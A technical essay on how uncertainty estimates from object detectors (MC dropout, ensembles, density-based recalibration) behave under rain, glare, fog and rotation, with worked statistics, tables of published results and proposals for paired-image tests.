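A single image can disprove a claim that something never happens. The plates of food show that a detector's high score does not guarantee a sensible label. The BDD100K image with accurate boxes shows that variance can stay low on an unfamiliar dataset when the boxes fit.

Images also show what a failure looks like, which a dataset-wide score such as AUROC can't. In *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024) ran Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, many times with MC dropout. In one of their pictures, the outline of a truck varied most between passes where the truck meets its trailer, which suggests that some passes counted the trailer as part of the truck and others didn't.

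Heidecker and colleagues found mostly very low correlations between their uncertainty values and IoU on COCO and nuImages, even though the truck image strongly suggests that disagreement between passes goes with badly placed boxes. The image is a good source of ideas about why a detector fails, but a poor guide to how often the detector's uncertainty estimates are useful.

How much could a few images show about frequency in the best case? Suppose a paper prints five false detections, all with high uncertainty, and the researchers drew them at random from all the false detections. If a share p of all false detections has high uncertainty, the chance that all five do is p⁵. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the p for which this chance is 5%:

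p⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

High uncertainty on five out of five false detections is therefore compatible with a true share of only 55%, in which case nearly half of all false detections would have low uncertainty. To raise the bound to 90%, the researchers would have to sample 29 false detections and find high uncertainty on every one; for 95%, they would need 59. The detections also have to be independent, because five false boxes on reflections in the same wet street provide little more evidence than one.

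Hand-picked images don't support such a bound. Suppose that only 20% of false detections have high uncertainty. Five false detections chosen at random would all have high uncertainty about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). But a researcher who looks through 50 random false detections has a 98% chance of finding at least five with high uncertainty to put in a figure. Researchers can do this without being dishonest, because a figure is usually meant to illustrate a method, and they naturally choose images on which the method has a clear effect.

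### What the figure leaves out

Even randomly chosen images would omit the boxes below the drawing threshold. Feng and colleagues used a probability threshold of 0.5, which is where entropy peaks. A false detection with a probability of 0.51 and an entropy of 0.693 nats therefore appears in the picture, while a real car with a probability of 0.45 doesn't, even though its entropy is almost as high, at 0.688 nats.

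A figure showing only detections that scored at least 0.25 would have left out more than a third of those that Sahu and colleagues got with a minimum score of 0.01.

Figures of errors often lack a comparison with correct detections in the same conditions. For example, if 80 of 100 false detections in rain have high uncertainty, but so do 720 of 900 correct ones, then 10% of the detections with high uncertainty are false, the same share as among all 1,000. High uncertainty therefore does not help identify false detections in this case, although a figure showing only the false ones would suggest that it does.

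Measurements can lack a comparison too. *Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (2021) trained YOLO detectors on Pascal VOC, tested them on COCO and treated higher entropy as better. For YOLOv5, entropy was 0.315 without Monte Carlo DropBlock and 0.390 with it. The comparison doesn't include entropy for familiar images, so a method that added 0.075 to every detection, familiar or not, would have produced the same result. COCO also contains all 20 Pascal VOC classes, so many of the detections that became more uncertain may have been correct.

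Images of different scenes are also hard to compare. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) presents example images from clear, foggy, rainy and night-time driving alongside its measured results, and notes that the detector found fewer objects in the rain image. Unless the images show the same traffic, the rainy street may have had fewer vehicles. The measurements can support the conclusion that accuracy falls in rain, but the images add little evidence for it.

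An image alone is also not enough to determine which kind of uncertainty it shows. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with raindrops and sun glare. *MUAD* (2022), a synthetic dataset of driving scenes, also assumes that unfamiliar weather causes aleatoric uncertainty and that unfamiliar objects cause epistemic uncertainty, but presents this as a hypothesis. That caution is justified because unfamiliar rain can raise both kinds of uncertainty.

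### A test that would settle the matter

A better test would use pairs of images that show the same scene with and without the change, because uncertainty varies a lot between objects for reasons unrelated to the weather. Suppose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.2 across objects, and rain raises uncertainty by 0.03 on average. With 100 objects photographed in dry weather and 100 others in rain, the standard error of the difference is 0.028, so the rise is hardly distinguishable from chance. If the same 100 objects appear in both conditions and the change per object has a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is 0.005, and the rise is six times the standard error.

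*Wasserstein Dropout* (2020) trained one detector on each of six datasets and tested each detector on the other five. These tests show how a detector handles unfamiliar data in general. But datasets differ in camera, location and lighting all at once, so a change in uncertainty can't be traced to one of them. The paper's tests on blurred and noisy copies of the images make the cause easier to identify, because each copy differs from its original in only one way.

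Tests should also increase the rain, glare, rotation or distance in steps, since uncertainty can rise at first and then level off or fall. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) used driving clips with graded amounts of rain. It counted images with up to 10% rain as in-distribution and all others as out-of-distribution. A system that has to raise an alarm needs a cut-off, but an average over everything above 10% would mix light rain with downpours, so it is better to report each level separately. *MUAD* has separate sets for medium and high-intensity fog, rain and snow, and for unfamiliar objects with and without bad weather, which helps to separate the effect of the weather from that of the object.

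Every version of the scene needs labels, which make it possible to mark each detection as correct or false and to count the missed objects. Labeling takes almost no effort in a simulator. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* obtained its boxes automatically from a camera view that marks each object. With labels, there is also no need to decide whether a single box is "out-of-distribution". *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (2023) argues that this cannot be clearly defined, partly because images contain background objects outside the detector's classes. A paired test treats the amount of rain as a property of the whole image and checks only whether each box is correct.

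The researchers should choose the confidence threshold, the IoU threshold, the number of passes and all other settings on the clear images and then keep them fixed. When Heidecker and colleagues went from 10 to 100 passes on COCO, missed objects fell by 515, but detections without a matching object rose by 5,260. If the settings differed between dry and rainy images, a shift of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the rain.

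The uncertainty limit should also stay fixed, because a car in use can't look up the best limit for today's weather. With the invented detector A, for example, a limit of 0.4 keeps every detection on the dry street and rejects every detection in rain, including the five correct ones. The test should therefore report how many correct and how many false detections the limit rejects at each level of rain.

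For the same reason, it should never average the uncertainty of correct and false detections together. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports the two groups separately for a camera and a lidar detector, in clear weather, in dense fog and under an attack on the camera images. False detections had much higher average uncertainty than correct ones about both class and box. This is the right format, but averages alone can hide a large overlap between the groups, so each condition also needs an AUROC and the number of missed objects.

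### A recent test that comes close

In *Ev-YOLO*, Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues (2026) evaluated uncertainty using labels rather than pictures, which EvCenterNet relied on. They trained an evidential version of YOLOv8 on KITTI and tested it on two other driving datasets, nuScenes and MUSES, the second of which includes bad weather. For each box edge, YOLOv8 already predicts the probabilities of 16 possible distances from a reference point, so the entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the edge is. A box counted as correct if its IoU with a labelled box was at least 0.5.

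| Test images | Mean average precision, evidential version | AUROC, ordinary YOLOv8 | AUROC, evidential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.863 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| nuScenes | 0.173 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| MUSES | 0.067 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The evidential version separates correct from false boxes much better than the ordinary one on all three datasets. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues point out that its AUROC rises on unfamiliar data, which they consider consistent with uncertainty growing there. But an AUROC can't show whether uncertainties have grown, and it also rose for the ordinary detector. Part of the rise may come from the images. If a detector finds only the clearest cars in bad weather and most of its other boxes are badly wrong, correct and false boxes are easy to tell apart, and the objects it missed don't affect the AUROC.

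Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues fill some of these gaps with a second experiment. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the KITTI images and measured the average box uncertainty at the location of every labelled object, including objects the detector no longer found. Mielke's noise test left such objects out of the average, and box uncertainty seemed to fall. In this experiment it rose with every increase in noise, while mean average precision fell. The experiment compares the same images, with the same labels, at each noise level. However, it does not give a separate figure for the objects that the detector got wrong, and it does not test a change that resembles rain or glare more closely than random noise does.

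## Rain and glare

Rain and glare alter some parts of an image far more than others, whereas random noise changes every pixel in much the same way. Rain also changes the scene itself. These differences make it harder to predict which kind of uncertainty should rise, and harder to simulate either condition well.

### What rain does to an image

A large raindrop falls at about 8 metres per second, so during an exposure of 10 milliseconds it leaves a pale streak 8 centimetres long. Streaks are thin and half transparent, so they rarely hide a whole car, but they add edges that belong to no object. Drops on the lens or windscreen usually degrade the image more. They are out of focus, so each one blurs a patch of the image, and they can stay in place for many frames.

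Water on the road reflects cars and tail lights upside down, and a detector may put a box around a reflection. Rain and spray in the air scatter light, which washes out distant objects more than near ones. The sky is also darker, drivers turn on their headlights, and pedestrians put up umbrellas.

Real rainy images don't show all the effects of rain at once. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) describes the rainy images in nuScenes as dark and gloomy, with out-of-focus drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. The detector YOLOv2 did worse on them than on dry images. But the 609 rainy test images came from only 15 scenes, and the dry images came from other scenes, so differences between the places may explain part of the drop in performance.

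### What glare does to an image

Glare has three main effects. A pixel that collects more light than it can hold saturates and reads pure white. Light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen spreads a veil over the image, strongest near the sun. Reflections between the lens surfaces cause flare, which adds bright spots and streaks that aren't in the scene. The camera may also shorten its exposure because of the bright sky, which turns a pedestrian in front of the sun into a dark silhouette.

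Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between a veil and saturation. Suppose a pixel on a pedestrian's coat collects 4,000 photons and a pixel on the road behind it collects 5,000. Photon counts vary at random by roughly the square root of their size, so the difference of 1,000 has a standard deviation of √9,000 ≈ 95. The difference is easy to detect because it is more than ten times the noise.

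A veil that adds 40,000 photons to both pixels leaves the difference between them at 1,000 but raises its standard deviation to √89,000 ≈ 298, so the difference is now only 3.4 times the noise. Software can subtract the veil but not the extra noise. If each pixel can hold at most 40,000 photons, both record the same value and the outline of the coat disappears.

### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

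A detector trained on more labelled images would learn that a red smear under a car is a reflection, so its uncertainty about the smear is mostly epistemic. More images would not help it locate the edge of a coat when glare has saturated the pixels, so its uncertainty about the edge is aleatoric.

Real images combine hidden detail with unfamiliar appearance. A raindrop on the lens hides part of a bumper and also adds an unfamiliar blur, so a photograph can't capture the first effect without the second.

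The detector's estimates can also mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If no training image has drops on the lens, the network has never learned how large the errors behind a drop tend to be, so its aleatoric estimate can be too low where the most information is lost.

Researchers could roughly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by training one detector with rainy images and another without, then running both on the same new rainy images. If the detector trained with rainy images is less uncertain, the difference is epistemic. *MUAD* doesn't allow this comparison in its standard form, because its training and validation images contain only normal weather.

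### Single objects in simulated rain

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, measured how rain affects ensembles and MC dropout on a simpler task than detection. They cut single objects out of BDD100K street images, scaled each crop to 256 × 256 pixels, and trained one network to classify the object and another to place a box around it. The seven classes were cars, trucks, buses, bikes, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights.

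They compared the EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny architectures. Each ensemble had five members, and MC dropout used 20 passes. A software filter then added two levels of rain and two levels of fog to the 4,867 test crops. The test is paired because the objects are identical at every level.

ConvNeXt-Tiny coped best with the changed conditions overall. Its results for naming the object were:

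| Test crops | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, MC dropout | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Light rain | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.854 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Heavy rain | 0.729 | 0.775 | 0.697 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Light fog | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.909 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
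| Heavy fog | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |

Heavy rain made about one answer in four wrong. The ensemble stayed 4.6 percentage points ahead of the single network, while MC dropout fell 3.2 points behind it. The calibration error (ECE) stayed small for all three.

Diet and colleagues don't report average uncertainty, but their accuracy and ECE figures put limits on it. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, because overconfident and underconfident bins offset each other in that gap but not in the ECE. The ensemble's average confidence was therefore between 0.950 and 0.972 on the unaltered crops and between 0.762 and 0.788 in heavy rain, a fall of at least 16 percentage points. The same calculation gives a fall of at least 17 points for the single network and at least 22 for MC dropout.

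Uncertainty about the class rose in heavy rain by about as much as it should have. Ovadia and colleagues found that their classifiers' calibration got clearly worse under artificial distortion, but that isn't inevitable. However, confidence reflects aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together. The single network's confidence also fell a long way, and that drop can't come from disagreement between ensemble members.

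A low ECE doesn't show that wrong answers had lower confidence than right ones. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the true label, gives some evidence of this. If the ensemble had given its answer a probability of 0.775 on every crop in heavy rain and divided the rest evenly among the other six classes, its Brier score would have been about 0.39. The measured score was 0.306, and lower is better, so confidence was probably higher on right answers than on wrong ones. An AUROC would measure this directly.

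### Box variance in heavy rain

The two methods behaved very differently when placing boxes. Diet and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood, which, apart from a constant, is the loss used to train a network to predict its own box variance. Here the variance comes from the spread between passes or ensemble members, and the loss is high when that spread is small relative to the error. Suppose the standard deviation σ of a box edge is 2 pixels and the error grows from 4 to 12 pixels in the rain. The loss rises by 16 if σ stays at 2, but by only 1.1 if σ grows to 6.

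| Test crops | Mean IoU, ensemble | Mean IoU, MC dropout | Box loss, ensemble | Box loss, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.867 | 0.857 | 12.6 | 5.9 |
| KITTI, a different camera and city | 0.837 | 0.832 | 33.9 | 6.4 |
| Light rain | 0.826 | 0.805 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Heavy rain | 0.768 | 0.739 | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| Heavy fog | 0.797 | 0.783 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

MC dropout's loss almost quadrupled in heavy rain, so on at least some crops its variance was far too small for the error. The dropout rate was only 5%, which may have kept the passes too similar. The average loss is also sensitive to a few extreme crops, as Diet and colleagues warn, so the increase may not mean that most boxes had a misleading variance.

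The ensemble's loss fell slightly in heavy rain even though its boxes got worse. Its members almost certainly disagreed more, since the same variances with larger errors would have raised the loss. This is some of the best evidence that epistemic uncertainty about a box can increase in rain. But the ensemble's loss on unaltered crops was already twice that of MC dropout, which suggests that its members agreed too closely even in good conditions. On KITTI, where the boxes were only a little less accurate, the loss was three times as high as in heavy rain.

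Diet and colleagues conclude from results pooled over the three architectures that heavy fog harms boxes more than heavy rain does. They attribute this to unclear outlines, which should affect a box more than a class label. In their ConvNeXt-Tiny results, however, rain did more harm than fog, with a single network's mean IoU falling from 0.858 on unaltered crops to 0.784 in heavy fog and 0.769 in heavy rain. The conclusion may hold for the other two architectures, but it isn't a general rule.

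The best place for dropout also depended on the task. For classifying objects in rain, dropout in a single layer right after the feature extractor worked well, while dropout throughout the last few layers could make the network clearly less robust. For placing bounding boxes, dropout in that single layer made the uncertainty estimates much worse in every condition, but dropout just before the output improved their calibration. A detector has to do both tasks, so a single dropout setting may not suit it.

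### What the crops and the rain filter leave out

Every crop contains one main object and the networks always output a prediction, so there are no false detections on empty road and no missed objects. The tests therefore show how uncertainty changes when an object is known to be present, which is an easier problem than determining whether there is an object at all.

Diet and colleagues also removed objects less than 30 pixels wide, because enlarging them to crop size blurs them too much. Rain in the air affects distant objects most, and these are often small in the image, so the measured losses may understate those in a whole street scene.

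The training data also included rain. Of the 25,248 training crops, 1,896 (7.5%) came from rainy images, while only 36 came from fog. Fog still did less harm than rain to the class labels at both levels, which suggests that unfamiliar weather wasn't the main problem. One possible reason is that the training images already included random changes of colour and contrast, which look more like fog than like rain streaks. Another is that the filter's rain doesn't look much like the rain in the training images.

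*Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses real rainy images from BDD100K instead of simulated rain. It acknowledges that adding rain to clear images keeps the objects the same, but finds that most well-known methods don't produce realistic rain, especially as it appears from a moving vehicle. However, the real rainy images aren't paired with clear images of the same objects.

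The nuScenes images support this objection. They show drops on the lens but no visible streaks, so a filter that draws only streaks doesn't reproduce how rain looks in them. Diet and colleagues themselves cite earlier work that found little or no correlation, in image classifiers, between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones.

The study also includes real bad-weather images of 1,000 cars and 1,000 pedestrians from winter drives in Canada. ConvNeXt-Tiny classified 92.8% of them correctly, compared with 95.1% for the same two classes in the ordinary test set. Most of these images show snow, so the small drop is weak evidence about heavy rain. The ordinary test set also has 357 crops from rainy images, but the results combine them with the other crops. Separate figures for the rainy crops would help check the filter.

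### Complete detectors in fog and mixed weather

Fog is simpler to simulate than rain because its main effect depends only on distance. In fog with attenuation coefficient β, an object at distance d keeps a share e^(−βd) of its contrast. Yang and colleagues tested their detectors on the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to clear street images. The fog in this version has a coefficient of 0.02 per metre, so a car keeps 37% of its contrast at 50 metres, 14% at 100 metres and 5% at 150 metres.

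The detectors had trained on clear street images. The table shows accuracy (mean average precision, mAP), calibration error (D-ECE, lower is better) and overall quality (PDQ, higher is better), all multiplied by 100:

| Method | mAP, clear | mAP, fog | D-ECE, clear | D-ECE, fog | PDQ, clear | PDQ, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 37.8 | 26.1 | 11.8 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| MC dropout | 38.5 | 26.4 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
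| Deep ensemble | 38.8 | 26.4 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.3 | 17.5 |
| GroupEnsemble | 38.7 | 26.2 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 |

In fog, all four methods lost about a third of their accuracy. The ensemble's calibration error rose by 2.3 points and the single detector's by 5.3, so the ensemble's confidence scores were clearly more reliable, although it was hardly more accurate. Its members share an encoder trained before the fog appeared, so fully separate detectors might differ more from one another.

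The single detector's calibration error of 17.1 in fog does not show whether it was overconfident or underconfident. On clear Cityscapes images, the detector was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its scores implied. If fog lowered its scores more than its precision, the error would rise because the detector had become more underconfident. The figure also covers only boxes that scored above 0.3.

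The single detector's PDQ rose slightly in fog. The number of labelled objects is the same with and without fog, so either its matched boxes fitted better or it made fewer false detections. Fewer false detections seem more likely, since fog also obscures background clutter. Fog may therefore have made the uncertainty estimates worse even though PDQ did not fall.

Quality fell much further in *MUAD*. One version of Faster R-CNN had a mean average precision of 39.9% in normal weather, 25.0% in moderate bad weather and 14.0% in severe bad weather. Its PDQ in the same three conditions was 16.9%, 8.6% and probably 4.1%. The paper prints the last value as 0.041. This appears to be a fraction, because the same detector scored 3.9% on a similar severe-weather set that also contained unfamiliar objects.

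These sets pool rain, fog and snow, so they don't isolate the effect of rain. The normal and severe sets also don't contain matching images. Some of the fall in PDQ comes from missed objects.

*MUAD* reports calibration separately for networks that classify pixels, and their calibration is far worse than that for the crops. With the DeepLabv3+ network, an ensemble's ECE rose from 0.013 in normal weather to 0.450 in severe weather, and MC dropout's reached 0.385. With SegFormer, a transformer network, the ensemble's ECE reached 0.317 and MC dropout's reached 0.159. By comparison, the ensemble of Diet and colleagues had an ECE of 0.013 in heavy rain.

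The training data probably explain part of the gap, although the tasks (pixels versus crops) and the severity of the two simulations also differ. The training crops included rain and snow, whereas *MUAD* trains only on normal weather. A network whose confidence falls appropriately in rain may have learned this from rainy training images. If so, the fall is not evidence that uncertainty rises in weather the network has not seen. These results are also a reason not to assume that an ensemble is always better calibrated than MC dropout when conditions change.

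### Adjusting the scores of unfamiliar detections

Engineers often correct a detector's scores after training. They compare the scores with the share of correct detections on a held-out set of labelled images, then fit a function that adjusts the scores to match that share. The function is then fixed, so it adjusts a score of 0.8 in a snowstorm the same way as a score of 0.8 on a clear day.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, add a measure of how familiar each detection is. They use detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects, one working from six cameras and the other from lidar. Both belong to the DETR family, and just before the output, each query is a vector of 256 numbers that describes one candidate detection. The method has three steps:

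1. Collect the vectors of all correct detections on the training images.
2. For each class, fit a normalizing flow, a network that learns how densely such vectors fill each region of the space.
3. For a new detection, compute the density at its vector and use it to adjust the score.

One version of the adjustment changes the temperature T, the number by which the detector's logit is divided:

T(z) = T · (1 + γ tanh(s·z))

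Here z is how far the density lies above or below its usual value, s is a fitted sensitivity, and γ limits the effect. With γ = 0.2, the temperature can change by at most 20%. If T is 1 and the logit is 2, the score is 0.88, and the largest possible reduction lowers it to 0.84. This cap prevents very large corrections, but a very unfamiliar detection can therefore keep a high score.

Another version adds the density to the score in a weighted sum and fits a step function to the result, without such a cap. It had the lowest average calibration error for the camera detector. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted it on clean nuScenes images and tested it on artificially altered ones, averaging over three severity levels. The D-ECE, in percent, was:

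| Test images | Step function, score only | Step function, score and density |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Snow | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Fog | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Motion blur | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Brightness | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Darkness | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Average of the five alterations | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Adding density improved average calibration under changed conditions, but the gain comes entirely from darkness. Over the other four alterations, the version with density is slightly worse, at 7.4 compared with 7.2, and density made calibration worse in fog and motion blur. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is true of the averages but not of each condition.

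The method does better on a measure that also includes how far the centre of each box is from its true position. Density reduced the error on this measure for all five alterations, by 1.5 to 3 percentage points from starting values between 23% and 26%. It also helped more with a change of city than with most of the weather changes. When Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, density reduced the D-ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%.

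These mixed results fit the explanation Postels and colleagues gave for the poor performance of DDU, another density method. They argued that unusual features don't always make a prediction wrong.

Even on unaltered images, an ensemble of six detectors and MC dropout were both worse calibrated than a single detector without any correction, with a D-ECE of 9.1% and 9.5% respectively, compared with 8.6%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the matching step, which merged boxes on neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. The tests did not include rain, and the results for altered images cover only the single detectors, so they don't show how disagreement changes in snow or darkness.

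### The evidence on glare

None of these experiments tested glare, but PeSOTIF, a dataset by Peng and colleagues, contains some. Its name refers to the safety of the intended functionality, an engineering term concerning hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) describes the dataset as 1,126 frames of unusual traffic scenes. One part covers difficult surroundings, including natural conditions such as rain and perturbations added by hand, such as synthetic glare.

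That evaluation compared the boxes predicted by ten models, which process both images and text, with the labelled boxes in the dataset. This measures how well the models detect objects, but not whether their uncertainty rises in glare. Only a fraction of the 1,126 frames show glare, because the dataset covers many other hazards.

Painting glare onto a copy of a clear image gives a perfectly matched pair, but the camera recorded the original without the sun in view. A white patch painted over a pedestrian destroys the same information as saturation. However, a half-transparent veil lacks the photon noise that real glare adds, and it doesn't change the exposure elsewhere in the image. A detector may therefore cope with the painted veil and still fail when the sun is in front of the camera.

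Brightness tests are a poor substitute for glare tests. The brightness alteration had the highest calibration error of the five alterations in the table, with or without density, and it may saturate some pixels as glare does. But it brightens the whole image, whereas glare is concentrated around a light source and can leave half the street unaffected. An image that is bright all over is also easier to recognise as unusual than a single white patch, which can be mistaken for sky.

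Darkness is even less suitable for studying glare. Dimming a daytime image doesn't add oncoming headlights, the main source of glare at night. Real night images contain headlights, but they also have more noise and less colour, so a rise in uncertainty could come from any of these. *MUAD* mixes day and night images in all its test sets. It also has 102 images with the sun directly overhead, far outside the view of a forward-facing camera. In the simulated scenes that Postels and colleagues used, the sun sank lower as the rain grew heavier, so their result can't separate the effect of rain from that of a low sun.

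Bright sky played a part in the trailer crash that Kendall and Gal mention, but the crash isn't evidence about glare, because a white trailer can resemble a bright sky without any stray light in the lens. After a crash in glare, investigators could establish what the system failed to detect, but they would need a recording of the detector's uncertainty to tell whether it could have served as a warning.

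The prediction that glare produces low uncertainty inside a saturated patch and higher uncertainty around its edge therefore remains untested here. A simple test would be to mount two identical cameras side by side and shade one lens from direct sunlight with a small disc. Both cameras would record the same objects at the same moment, but only the unshaded one would have the veil and flare. Researchers could then measure uncertainty at every labelled object, including those the detector gave no box, and group the objects by their angle from the sun. If uncertainty were lowest where the most objects were missed, a car could not use it as a warning of glare.

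## Rotated objects and rotated cameras

Rotation is a cleaner test of epistemic uncertainty than rain or glare, and pairs of original and rotated images are easy to make. However, rotating an object changes its bounding box, so the new images need correct labels before we can tell which detections are wrong.

### Tilted cameras, unusual poses and rare headings

A camera that rolls around its line of sight, as on a banking drone, rotates everything in the image by the same angle. A camera that pitches up or down also changes the perspective and which objects hide others. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark of drone photographs, finds that detectors do better with the camera pointing straight down than at 30°, and suggests that this is because objects are less hidden and less distorted. Pitch can therefore raise aleatoric uncertainty too, while roll mostly doesn't.

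An object in an unusual pose, such as a car on its roof or a kneeling worker, does not match the upright scene around it. A kneeling body also has a different outline from a standing one, so rotating the image cannot turn one into the other.

A car crossing the road in front of a dashboard camera is upright but has a rare heading. The image shows the car's side instead of its rear, but the car is not rotated within the image. In aerial photographs and top-view lidar maps, which show the car from above, a change of heading does rotate it within the image.

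### Why a turned car looks like something new

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. If a car moves to the left, its features move left too and otherwise stay much the same. Turning the car changes the features themselves, because the filters don't turn with it.

A filter can detect vertical edges in a patch of 3 × 3 pixels by subtracting the sum of the left column from the sum of the right one. If the right column is bright (1) and the rest is dark (0), the filter gives 3. After a quarter turn, the bright pixels form a row, and the filter gives 0. The network probably has another filter for horizontal edges, but its later layers have learned combinations of features from upright cars, with wheels below windows, and may not respond to the same parts in another arrangement.

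Some networks are designed to handle rotation, but most detectors can only learn it from examples, which engineers can add by rotating the training images at random. *CAppleNet* (2026), a study of apple detection with YOLO11, notes that random rotation is off in the default training settings from Ultralytics, the developer of YOLO11. Allowing rotations of up to 15° lowered mean average precision from 0.921 to 0.912, but a difference this small between two training runs could be chance.

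The range of angles in training determines which angles are unfamiliar to a detector later. *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues, 2021) drew training angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15°, so about 95% of the images were within 30° of upright. A 10° tilt is common in such training data, but a quarter turn is far outside the usual range.

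### A turned object needs a different box

Most detectors output upright boxes, with edges parallel to those of the image. If a rectangular object of width w and height h turns by an angle θ of up to 90°, the smallest upright box around it has

width = w cos θ + h sin θ

height = w sin θ + h cos θ

A 100 by 40 pixel object turned by 30° needs an axis-aligned box of about 107 by 85 pixels. If the detector still outputs a centred 100 by 40 box, the correct box contains all of it, so the IoU is 4,000 / 9,023 = 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, the detection counts as false even if its class is right. If every MC dropout pass outputs that same box, the box variance is zero despite the error.

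These formulas are exact only if the object fills its labelled box to the corners. An ellipse that touches all four sides of the box needs an upright box of only 89 by 61 pixels after the rotation. The detector's unchanged box then has an IoU of 0.61 and counts as correct. The same detection can therefore count as correct or incorrect depending on the object's shape, which a labelled box does not record.

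The usual way to label a rotated image is to rotate the corners of each labelled box and draw an upright box around them. The new box always contains the object but can be much too large. In the ellipse example, a perfect detection has an IoU of 0.60 with the corner-based label, so it counts as false at a threshold of 0.75. A test of uncertainty that uses such labels would wrongly count this detection as a confident mistake.

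To find the shape that gives the best labels on average, Kalra and colleagues generated random shapes that fit a given box, turned them, and adjusted an assumed shape until its upright box overlapped those of the random shapes as much as possible. The result was an ellipse. They also changed the training loss so that it stops correcting a predicted box once the box is close enough to an uncertain label. They call this a "rotation uncertainty" loss, but it refers to uncertainty in the label, not in the detector.

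They then trained RetinaNet on turned COCO images and calculated the test labels from the objects' outlines. Average precision, in percent, was:

| Training labels | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned corners | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Ellipse | 38.2 | 36.8 | 33.6 | 30.0 |
| Ellipse and changed loss | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

At 30°, the detector lost almost half of its accuracy with corner-based labels, but only 17% with the ellipse and the changed loss. Bad training boxes can therefore cause much of what looks like a failure to recognise rotated objects. A detector that learns its own box variance might also learn the errors in these labels and report aleatoric uncertainty unrelated to the image.

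Quarter turns avoid the problem, because an upright box turned by 90° is still upright and still fits. They are the safest choice for datasets that have boxes but no outlines. Detectors that use rotated boxes also avoid the problem if the labels record the angle.

### Rotated digits

Rotation became a test of uncertainty with an experiment on handwritten digits in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). Gal and Ghahramani trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and showed it a "1" at 12 successive angles. They ran each image through the network 100 times, each time switching off a random half of the units before the last layer. The network labelled the first five images "1", the next two "5" and the last five "7". For the images labelled "5", the probabilities varied so much between passes that they recommend asking a person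 for the label.

That example used one digit, chosen to illustrate the method. Ovadia and colleagues later rotated the MNIST test images by increasing angles, and accuracy fell for every method they tried, including MC dropout and ensembles of ten networks. As with distorted photographs, recalibrating on unaltered images did not keep the models well calibrated on rotated ones.

*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) gives figures for two angles. Its own method models uncertainty in only a selected subset of the weights.

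| Method | Error, 45° | ECE, 45° | Error, 60° | ECE, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| MC dropout | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Ensemble | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Subnetwork inference | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. For MC dropout, that would be 0.67 + 0.19 = 0.86 at 45° and 0.38 + 0.43 = 0.81 at 60°. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points between the two angles, but confidence would have fallen by only 5, and the ensemble did hardly any better.

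The effect of rotation on uncertainty depends on the digit. In *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026), uncertainty stayed low for a "0" at every angle, since a rotated "0" is still a "0". It was high for an upside-down "4", even when the network classified it correctly. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) found that accuracy recovered near 180°, but for some models the quality of the predicted probabilities hardly did. The paper suggests that the networks confidently classify an upside-down "6" as a "9".

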